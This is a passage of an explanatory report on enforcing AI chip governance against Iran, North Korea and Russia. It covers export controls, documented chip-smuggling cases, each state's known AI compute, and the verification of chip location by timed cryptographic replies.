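# Enforcing AI governance against hostile states through chip reporting, limits on fabrication and military force

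## Why AI rules are enforced through chips

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware that AI systems run on. The United States has practised a simple form of it since 2022 by requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China and Russia. Some researchers want governments to go further and use hardware to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Some governments would refuse such limits, and Iran, North Korea and Russia are the usual examples. Other governments could respond by withholding chips and the machines that make them, using chips that report their location or activity, searching for hidden chip plants, and finally resorting to sabotage or bombing.

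### What an AI chip is

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. A factory called a fab prints many copies of the circuit side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The printing step, lithography, uses light, and its most advanced form uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each generation of chipmaking technology, or process node, is named after a length in nanometres, which was once the size of the smallest feature on the chip. The number no longer matches any physical dimension, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

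An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it running.

Advanced AI needs thousands of these chips because training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply at training runs of 10^26 operations. One H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024 from the American designer Nvidia, would need about 7,900 years to complete such a run if it sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Twenty thousand of them would finish in under five months. Clusters of that size exist. Sastry and colleagues cite one that Amazon announced, and calculate that its chips and servers would draw more than 25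 megawatts, excluding cooling.

The leading companies have since gone far beyond this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents", and that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million worldwide. The unit compares chips by their rated peak speed. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s.

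Some dangerous systems need less hardware than this. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised models do impressive things with far less computing power, and rules on chips would largely fail to cover them.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Besides chips, an AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published or stolen them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the owner cannot take them back. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also a file, which a thief needs to copy only once.

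A chip is a physical object, and only one user can have a given share of its capacity at a time. Whoever holds it can deny others access, if necessary by cutting its power. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, because they sit in buildings as big as several football fields, with large cooling plants and power lines. Sastry and colleagues add that very few companies can make chips, which is the most important advantage for enforcement against an unwilling state.

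Design is the least concentrated step. Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI chips during the boom at 70 to 90 percent, but reports that it has slipped in the last year or so. Nvidia now supplies about three-fifths of AI chips, measured by computing power shipped, and Google about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). This decline matters less for enforcement because the rival designers mostly depend on the same few factories.

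The most important of these belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It took 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and SMIC of China 5.4 percent. Those figures include old and simple chips. TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an AI agreement.

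TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of EUV lithography machines. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chipmakers may be able to produce high-end chips without EUV, but considerably less efficiently.

Three companies share the market for high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 percent, Samsung at 33 percent and Micron at 18 percent for the second quarter of 2026 (the figures are rounded). The Chinese firm CXMT's share of the ordinary memory market rose from 4 to 10 percent in a year, but CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint's figures for high-bandwidth memory.

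All these dominant firms are based in the United States or in a country that relies on it for security. China is the worrying exception because it has its own chip designers and fabs, although their output is still small. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72 percent in the United States. A government that the United States has cut off can try to buy from China instead, so the leverage that the supply chain gives over Iran or Russia depends partly on what China can make and whom it will sell to.

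### Which rules, and on what legal footing

Three kinds of rule appear in the literature. A sales ban keeps chips from particular buyers. A training cap lets a state own chips but forbids training runs above a set amount of computation. A halt stops all development of more capable AI, at least for a time.

Only the ban on sales exists today, in the form of national export controls. No treaty in force limits AI chips or the training of AI models. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed plans and described the agreements as proposals.

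Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates obligations only for states that consent to it. An AI treaty would therefore not bind a state that stayed out, even if most governments adopted it. For example, if Iran never signed a treaty capping AI training, it would not breach that treaty by exceeding the cap.

Export controls avoid this difficulty because they bind the seller. A government can forbid its own companies to ship to Russia without Russia's consent. The United Nations Security Council can go further and oblige every member state to stop selling. It has sanctioned North Korea since 2006, and its Resolution 2397 of 2017 bars sales to the country in whole customs categories that include computers and chips. Its older sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure to restore them, but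 Iran, Russia and China reject the result as void. Russia can veto any Council measure against itself, so the sanctions on it come from the United States, the European Union and their partners under their own laws.

Military force has a much narrower legal basis. The UN Charter allows it in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and on an ordinary reading, building a data centre is not an armed attack.

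"Hostile" is the enforcing governments' description. The US Commerce Department lists China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as "foreign adversaries". Russia, in turn, keeps an official list of "unfriendly" states, North Korea justifies its weapons by what it calls the hostile policy of the United States, and Iran describes American sanctions as illegal coercion. None of these three would accept a rule on AI chips written in Washington as a neutral safety measure, and they will react to enforcement accordingly.

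### States that sign, cheat or refuse

Much of the writing on verification assumes that a state has agreed to some terms, which leaves open how much of it applies to Iran or North Korea. It helps to distinguish three situations.

Almost every verification tool works in a state that has signed an agreement and lets inspectors in. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt, describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras. It judges that this could start almost at once with present technology. Checking what the chips compute is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious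 effort. A halt is therefore easier to check than a cap, since an inspector can see that a machine is off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this. If its technical body cannot tell what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means confirm that they stay off. States that accept supervision may keep using their chips, which gives them a reason to join.

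A state that signs an agreement and then cheats will probably do so where inspectors do not go. It may leave some chips off its declaration or split a large training run across many small sites. The agreement still helps because it creates records that others can compare with chip deliveries, power use and insiders' testimony. Some agreements would also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and a state's refusal to allow one would be some evidence that it is cheating.

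A state that never agreed to AI rules has made no declaration and admits no inspectors, which leaves far fewer ways to enforce the rules. This case matters most for Iran, North Korea and Russia.

| Means | Signatory that permits inspection | Signatory that cheats | State that never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips and chipmaking tools | Rarely needed | Stops new supplies after discovery | Works while suppliers hold together and smugglers fail |
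| Inspectors, cameras, audited records | Work | Work at declared sites | Absent |
| Reporting functions in the chip | Work | Work until the state defeats them | Only on chips that left the factory with them, and only until the state defeats them |
| Satellites and other intelligence | A useful cross-check | Main way to find undeclared sites | Main way to find any site |
| Sabotage and military force | No occasion | Possible | Possible |

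Harack and colleagues separate cooperative verification, in which the inspected state helps to prove its own compliance, from unilateral verification by satellite and espionage. They consider unilateral verification of limited use for rules about computation, because one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another's computers are doing. A government may find a data centre in Russia from outside, but it will struggle to tell a forbidden training run from weather forecasting. In practice, a cap on training therefore becomes a rule about who may have large numbers of AI chips at all, which is much harsher and gives the targeted state more reason to resist.

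### Deny, detect, attribute, respond

Enforcing AI rules against a state that never agreed to them has four steps. Other governments first try to deny the state chips. If that fails, they have to detect the chips or the plant that makes them, show which government is responsible and that the purpose is forbidden, and respond in a way that stops the activity.

A simple model shows how the steps combine. Let *d* be the probability that denial alone keeps the state below the dangerous level. Let *s*, *a* and *r* be the probabilities that detection, attribution and response each succeed, given that the steps before them have gone as described. Then

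P(enforcement works) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *s* × *a* × *r*

Suppose that *s*, *a* and *r* are each 0.5, a guess made only for illustration. If denial fails outright, the other three steps together succeed one time in eight. If denial has a 0.8 chance of working, they raise the total only from 0.8 to 0.825. With values like these, most of the protection comes from denial. The later steps add much protection only if all three are likely to succeed.

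Denying chips to a covert AI programme works fairly well for now. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fabrication plant for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. They worry that better algorithms will reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. A smaller programme could then rely on smuggled or older chips, and eventually on a modest plant of its own.

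Detection weakens sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Partly denying a state chips can make detection harder, since a state with few chips has less to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on open sources, covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites, in September 2026. But most of the owners had little reason to hide their sites, and some advertise them.

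Attribution gets less attention in this literature, but a case could easily fail on it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could trace another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. A state under sanctions could also rent chips in a third country through a front company. The building visible by satellite would then be in a country whose government may have broken no rule.

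A government that finds a forbidden AI project in another state can respond with a protest, more sanctions, a cyberattack or an air strike. If that state is already under heavy sanctions, most of the milder options have been used, and the government may have to choose between tolerating the project and attacking it. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would openly threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

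## Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools

Governments deny AI chips to other states mainly through export controls, laws that forbid sending listed goods or know-how abroad without a licence. American controls matter most because American companies design most AI chips, and the US government also claims authority over many chips made in foreign factories.

### How an export control works

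The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, keeps a list of sensitive products, with AI chips under the number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main test for a chip is its "total processing performance", which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to sell in China, scores about 2,400.

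Sellers must apply for a licence to sell a listed chip to a restricted country. Officials consider who will use the chip and for what, and may approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026. Officials normally refuse applications for Iran, North Korea and Russia.

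BIS can also send an officer to the buyer, before the sale or after delivery, to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. It has few people for these end-user checks. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the bureau lacks the staff and tools to follow chips through global supply chains, and recommends posting officers where goods change hands on their way to a forbidden buyer.

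Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made outside the United States needs an American licence for certain destinations if the chip, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of listed American technology. TSMC's plants in Taiwan use such equipment, so the American government can forbid the sale of a Taiwanese-made chip to Russia even when no American company designed it. Another rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 percent but 10 percent for Iran and North Korea.

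This reach depends on the factory knowing who its customer is. TSMC is barred from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, but CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million of them from TSMC.

Conspiring to break the export laws carries up to 20 years in prison, and a company can lose its right to buy American goods. But courts are slow, and prosecutors need a defendant they can bring to trial. Prosecutors announced the first charges against Huawei in early 2019. In November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts, some of which concerned business in Iran and North Korea and false statements meant to hide wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). Sentencing is due in September 2027. Huawei blames isolated acts by a few employees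 and will appeal.

### Chips, machines and upkeep

A ban on finished chips works quickly, because AI developers need new chips every year or two to keep up and feel a shortage within months. It is also the easiest ban to break, because a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in a small box and runs for years without help from its maker.

Lithography machines are harder to smuggle than chips because they are enormous, only ASML and a few other companies make them, and the maker's engineers usually install them. The Netherlands licensed the sale of one extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to a Chinese customer in 2018, but let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, and ASML never shipped it. Since 2023 the Dutch government has also restricted exports of the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous type. Japan restricts exports by its own toolmakers, and the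 United States has controlled exports of tools for making advanced chips since October 2022.

A ban on chipmaking tools acts later than a ban on chips, but its effect lasts longer. It changes little at first because existing plants keep running and their owners may have bought extra machines before the ban. The effect grows as other countries move to newer process nodes that the old machines cannot print efficiently. To catch up, the targeted country would have to develop its own machines, which took ASML decades.

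A leak in the tool controls can give a state far more chips than a leak in the chip controls, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. If smugglers bring a state 5,000 AI chips a year and each stays useful for five years, the state never has more than 25,000 useful chips. If it instead acquires the tools for a small plant that finishes 1,000 wafers a month, with about 60 large chips on each wafer, of which 30 percent work, it can make about 216,000 working chips a year for as long as the plant runs.

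Controls on parts, materials and servicing affect machines a country already owns. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, and a plant consumes light-sensitive chemicals and very pure gases every day. If suppliers withdraw, output should fall as stocks run out and machines lose precision. How fast it falls depends on the size of the stockpile and on whether local engineers can improvise repairs. Many of the suppliers are Dutch or Japanese, so the United States needs their governments' help or has to coerce them.

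None of the three states has a large advanced chip industry, so controls on chipmaking tools affect them mostly through China. If China makes fewer AI chips, it has fewer to sell to Iran or Russia.

### Three sanctions regimes

| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who forbids the sale | The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others, under their own laws | Mainly the United States; the disputed UN sanctions list nuclear and missile goods | All UN members, under Resolution 2397, as well as national laws |
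| What the ban covers | Advanced chips and many ordinary electronic parts | Almost all American goods and services | All machinery and electronics |
| Who looks for breaches | National customs and export agencies | National customs and export agencies | A UN panel until April 2024; a team of 11 states since October 2024 |
| Main gap | Trading partners that never joined | Grey-market dealers | The Chinese border |

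The ban on North Korea is formally the strongest of these, because China and Russia voted for it and remain bound by it, but it is weakly supervised. From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated breaches and reported to the Security Council. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. The United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October. The team publishes its findings, but it is outside the UN and doesn't include China or Russia, so it has little means of getting answers from them, though they are the two countries that matter most.

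The export-control coalition against Russia formed within days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its members are home to almost every maker of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, but Russian importers can buy these goods in India, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China, which never joined.

### Shell firms and resellers

Most of the public evidence on smuggling concerns China. It still shows methods that a buyer for Iran or Russia could use.

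KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in a $160 million scheme run through Hao Global, a shell firm with little real business. The firm bought H100 and H200 chips from a North Carolina supplier with more than $50 million that prosecutors traced to China, and labelled the shipments as adapter cards and similar goods. Investigators seized some of the chips and said they had kept roughly another $100 million worth from leaving the country, so the $160 million overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Prosecutors did not say whether any government was behind the purchases.

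A reseller is harder to catch because it may be a real company with its own data centres. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that grew out of a Chinese cloud company, imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and is under investigation, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026). The imports themselves may have been lawful, so investigators need to establish where the hardware went and who used it.

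The best-documented example of a reseller scheme involves Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors filed an indictment on 17 March 2026 and made it public two days later. The indictment charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

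Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and that others then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. When the Commerce Department wanted to inspect the stock, according to prosecutors, Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen and move the labels and serial numbers. Sun then lied to the inspecting officer, they say.

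The often-quoted figure of $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Assuming an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, those servers would contain about 8,000 to 14,000 chips.

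Only part of this has been through a court. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea makes the general outline of the scheme credible, but it does not convict anyone else. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, although it has received a grand jury subpoena. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the buyer was a Bangkok firm and that the Chinese company Alibaba was one of several final customers.

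Nobody knows how much is smuggled in total. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has said he fears the smuggling his officers catch is "just the tip of the iceberg". CSIS cites an estimate that more than 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022. The estimate is doubtful, because Nvidia designed its downgraded chips for legal sale in China and sold many of them there openly.

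### What the three states have obtained

The evidence on North Korea is the thinnest. Daily NK, a news site that relies on informants, reports that North Korean trading companies in China have been buying computers and parts for state agencies, including top-end GPUs that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. It says smugglers carry the goods over the border from Liaoning and Jilin provinces. Its one unnamed source only presumed that the GPUs were for hacking, weapons and AI. The report is plausible, since North Korea has long smuggled electronics, but the source gave no quantities, so the scale of the smuggling is unclear.

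Iranian officials talk openly about buying GPUs. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, said in April 2025 that his office had spent a considerable part of its resources on them, according to Press TV's *Iran making heavy investment in buying GPUs* (2025). Press TV is a state broadcaster, and Afshin gave no figure. Iran very likely did buy GPUs, but "heavy investment" is an official's description of his own work.

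Afshin also promised a national "GPU farm", a data centre full of GPUs for training AI. Accounts conflict on when it opened. When he presented Iran's national AI platform in early 2025, the government agency CISTC credited an existing GPU farm with making the platform possible, in *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reported that in August he was still promising to have all the GPUs running by late September.

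At least part of the farm opened, but there is no clear confirmation that all of it ever came into service. The platform, at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, began working in May 2025, and 50 to 60 organisations were using it by January 2026, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's Arabic newspaper report *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران*. An attack damaged its building in April 2026. Tehran Times' *AI expo opens to showcase domestic capabilities, promote technology use in governance* reports that officials exhibited the platform again that November, along with AI assistants for government offices that were mostly still in testing.

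Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that Iran's AI infrastructure has a capacity of about 10 petaflops, or 10^16 operations a second, and that the plan is to reach 300 to 400 petaflops in 2026. It doesn't give the precision of the arithmetic, which greatly affects how many chips the figure implies. At 16-bit precision, 10 petaflops is the capacity of about ten H100s. At the 64-bit precision used in scientific computing, where an H100 is much slower, matching that figure could take as many as 300. Even 300 H100s would need about 26 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, at the sustained speed assumed earlier.

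Prices and budgets also suggest that Iran has a small stock of AI chips. According to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*, Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price on grey markets, and the government has earmarked only $115 million for AI after early talk of $20 billion. If an H100 sells for $30,000 elsewhere, $115 million would buy about 1,300 at triple the price. These separate pieces of evidence are consistent enough to support moderate confidence that Iran's civilian programme is small, but they reveal little about what the military may have bought.

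The high price also has a drawback for enforcement, because it pays for lost shipments. Suppose that a smuggler buys at price *P*, sells at *kP* and loses a fraction *q* of the chips to customs. Ignoring other costs, he breaks even when

*q* = 1 − 1/*k*

With *k* = 3, customs officers would have to seize two-thirds of the chips before the seizures alone made the trade unprofitable. They are unlikely to seize that many, so much of the deterrence has to come from the threat of prison.

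Russia has probably obtained the most chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2024, citing trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent about 1,100 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight AI chips. The records are stronger evidence than an official's claim, but they list only the servers, not the chips inside. The price of about $270,000 each is consistent with full servers. If all of them were full, Russia received nearly 9,000 AI chips in five months. In a single cluster, those chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about eleven months.

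Controls on ordinary components have had similar results. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of the electronics and other goods most useful for weapons in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the invasion. The school has an interest in stricter sanctions, but its method of comparing customs records over time is sound. Few of those goods were AI chips, but the imports show that a large coalition can maintain a ban for years while barely reducing the flow of small electronic parts.

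### Renting chips abroad

A developer can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre, sending its data over the internet and downloading the trained model. Export controls were written for goods that cross a border, but here the chip stays where its licence allows. CSIS regards this as a loophole that could make the controls obsolete, and wants cloud companies to verify their customers as banks do.

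The gap is narrower for Iran than for China. American sanctions on Iran cover services as well as goods, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not offer their clouds there. An Iranian developer would need a front company or a provider outside American reach. North Koreans already use foreign AI models under false identities. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a North Korean who pasted live subtitles from a job interview into a language model and read out its replies. But using a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and a provider that hosts thousands of chips for one customer has much more reason to check that customer's identity.

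The enforcing side is better off if a hostile state rents chips than if it smuggles them. A provider that rents out chips keeps the hardware and can cut off the customer as soon as someone discovers the deception, whereas a chip smuggled into Tehran is out of the enforcing side's reach.

### The MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act

Two bills in the US Congress would tighten these controls. Neither was law on 4 December 2026, but both were close to being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version contained both measures by November. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to put them in the joint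 text on 3 December. Both chambers still had to pass that text and send it to the president.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and the White House added provisions on that point, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 had already taken a first step in this direction.

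Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments over what companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell to China. The administration would then impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have stopped those companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The negotiated version would let them continue with American permission, so its effect would depend on how often officials grant it. A third measure, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to carry a location or inventory check.

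The direct effect on Iran, North Korea and Russia would be small, because American law already forbids nearly all such sales to them. The Chinese government denounces the three bills as an attempt to turn trade into a weapon.

### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Export controls give the targeted country a reason to build its own chip industry. CSIS notes that Beijing has used earlier controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. If he is right, a ban gives Chinese companies customers and revenue they could not have won in open competition. Those companies could eventually sell AI chips to Iran or Russia without US approval, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

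Supporters of controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chip production a goal of its industrial plan in 2015, years before the American controls of 2022. They also argue that money and determination cannot make up for a lack of EUV machines.

This reply works much better for tools than for chips. A government that bans chips but keeps selling tools gives a Chinese company both a protected market and the equipment to serve it. That is the worst combination for making denial last, and it is a good argument for something like the MATCH Act if there are to be chip controls at all. The objection has less force in Iran and North Korea, because they have so little industry that greater demand for local chips cannot produce many soon.

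CSIS, which is sceptical of technical fixes, concludes from the rise of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that export controls can delay AI development but cannot decisively block it. Controls that eventually fail could still be enough to enforce a halt of a few years, meant to give researchers time to make AI safer, but not a permanent cap on training.

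## Chips that report where they are

Officials usually lose track of an exported AI chip soon after its first sale. Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud providers. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia sees very little beyond its direct customers, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Location verification would let officials check where a chip is years after the sale without visiting it. The chip exchanges a short message with a server, and the time this takes puts an upper limit on the distance between them.

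### Measuring distance with a timed reply

The check needs a server in a known place, called a landmark, and a secret key inside the chip. The maker gives each chip a different key at the factory and keeps a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. The check then has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
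3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed this number.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, or someone could record an old answer and replay it.

No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, whose speed *c* is about 300 km per millisecond (ms). During the elapsed time *t* the signal goes out and comes back, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

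*d* ≤ *c* · *t* / 2

Suppose a seller has a licence to ship a chip to Dubai, and a landmark in Dubai receives the chip's reply after 2 ms. The chip is then at most 300 km/ms × 2 ms / 2 = 300 km away. It cannot be in Tehran, which is about 1,200 km from Dubai and would be ruled out by any reply in under 8 ms. A reply after 10 ms would allow a distance of up to 1,500 km, so the chip could be in Tehran or in the next building with a slow connection.

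Ruling out all of Iran is harder. The Iranian port of Bandar Abbas is about 240 km from Dubai, inside the 300 km circle. It is about 360 km from Abu Dhabi, though, so a chip that also answers a second landmark server there within 2 ms cannot be in Bandar Abbas. The nearest part of the Iranian mainland is roughly 150 km from Dubai, and to exclude that, the chip would have to answer the Dubai landmark in about 1 ms.

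The method is even harder to use near North Korea's borders. Seoul is about 50 km from the border, which leaves a timing margin of a third of a millisecond. No landmark could distinguish the Chinese city of Dandong from the North Korean city of Sinuiju, which is just across a river. The method works best when the forbidden territory is far from where the chip should be.

### Why delay cannot make a chip seem nearer

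Real messages travel more slowly than the formula assumes. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, cables take detours, and routers hold messages in queues. The chip also needs time to sign. If *L* is the length of the cable, *v* the speed of the signal in it and *δ* the sum of all other delays, then

*t* = 2*L* / *v* + *δ*

The bound holds whatever the exact values are, because the cable is at least as long as the straight-line distance, *v* is at most *c*, and *δ* is never negative. For example, if signing and queueing take 1 ms of a 2 ms reply, the message travelled through only 100 km of fibre each way, although the bound allows 300 km.

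A chip's holder can delay its answer but cannot shorten the time the signal takes to travel. He could make a chip in Dubai seem like it might be in Tehran, but he cannot get an answer from Tehran to Dubai in under 8 ms. An honest owner with a poor connection may therefore fail the check, but a smuggler cannot pass it unless he gets the key.

Signing can take longer than the signal's journey, which would make the measurement unreliable over short distances. In 1993 the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed a solution called distance bounding. The device commits to some secret bits in advance, answers the timed challenge with a trivial calculation, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. It is unclear whether today's AI chips could do this over an ordinary network connection.

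Only the strict bound proves that a chip is not in a forbidden place, but tighter estimates can help regulators choose whom to investigate. If they assume that the signal went through fibre all the way, a 10 ms reply puts the chip within 1,000 km and seems to rule out Tehran. The chip could be farther away if the signal went partly by radio, since radio waves travel through air at almost *c*. Regulators could also subtract the usual delay from detours and queues, which they would have to keep measuring as networks change. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that private fibre avoids much of this delay, so signals on it can arrive sooner than expected and make a chip look nearer than it is.

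### Satellites, audits and certificates

| Method | Precision | Main cost | What depends on the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Landmark servers and software | Keeping the chip online and its key intact |
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m | A receiver with a view of the sky | The signals that reach the receiver |
| Nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi | About 50 to 500 m in cities | An antenna for the chip | The signals that reach the antenna |
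| On-site audit | The exact rack | Staff and travel | Access to the building and to every box |
| Owner's certificate | Whatever address the owner gives | Almost nothing | Everything |

Timed replies are more useful for enforcement than satellite positioning because, although they give only a rough distance, the holder cannot shorten it. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but the chip works out its own position from radio signals, and the holder can feed it false ones. IAPS estimates that this can cost as little as $200. Satellite signals may also fail to reach the inside of a data centre.

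IAPS estimates that a system of timed replies in software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or less than $10 per chip across 100,000 chips. This is a forecast, and enforcement against determined cheats would add to the cost, but the method would still be cheap at ten times the estimate.

Audits can establish more than a timed reply, but an auditor sees only what the holder shows. Huang testified that Nvidia staff visited a data centre in Malaysia while looking into the Singapore firm Megaspeed, and that Nvidia suspended shipments after learning that it could not open certain boxes at one site. A holder could also deceive inspectors with dummy servers of the kind prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

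In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the costs and benefits of these methods. They judged that timed replies, or "pings", and physical inspections were the two best, and that pings were more cost-effective. They recommend pings backed by a small number of inspections.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by testing only a few, if they choose which ones to test. Suppose that a tenth of the chips an owner claims to have at a site are missing. An inspector who tests 30 of the claimed chips at random will find at least one missing with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. The inspector should have each chip sign a challenge on the spot, because a label can be false. The calculation fails if the owner can refuse to open some boxes, so a refusal has to count against the owner.

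### The secret key

A fast reply shows only that something holding the chip's key is near the landmark. If someone extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Dubai can send the same reply while the chip runs in Tehran.

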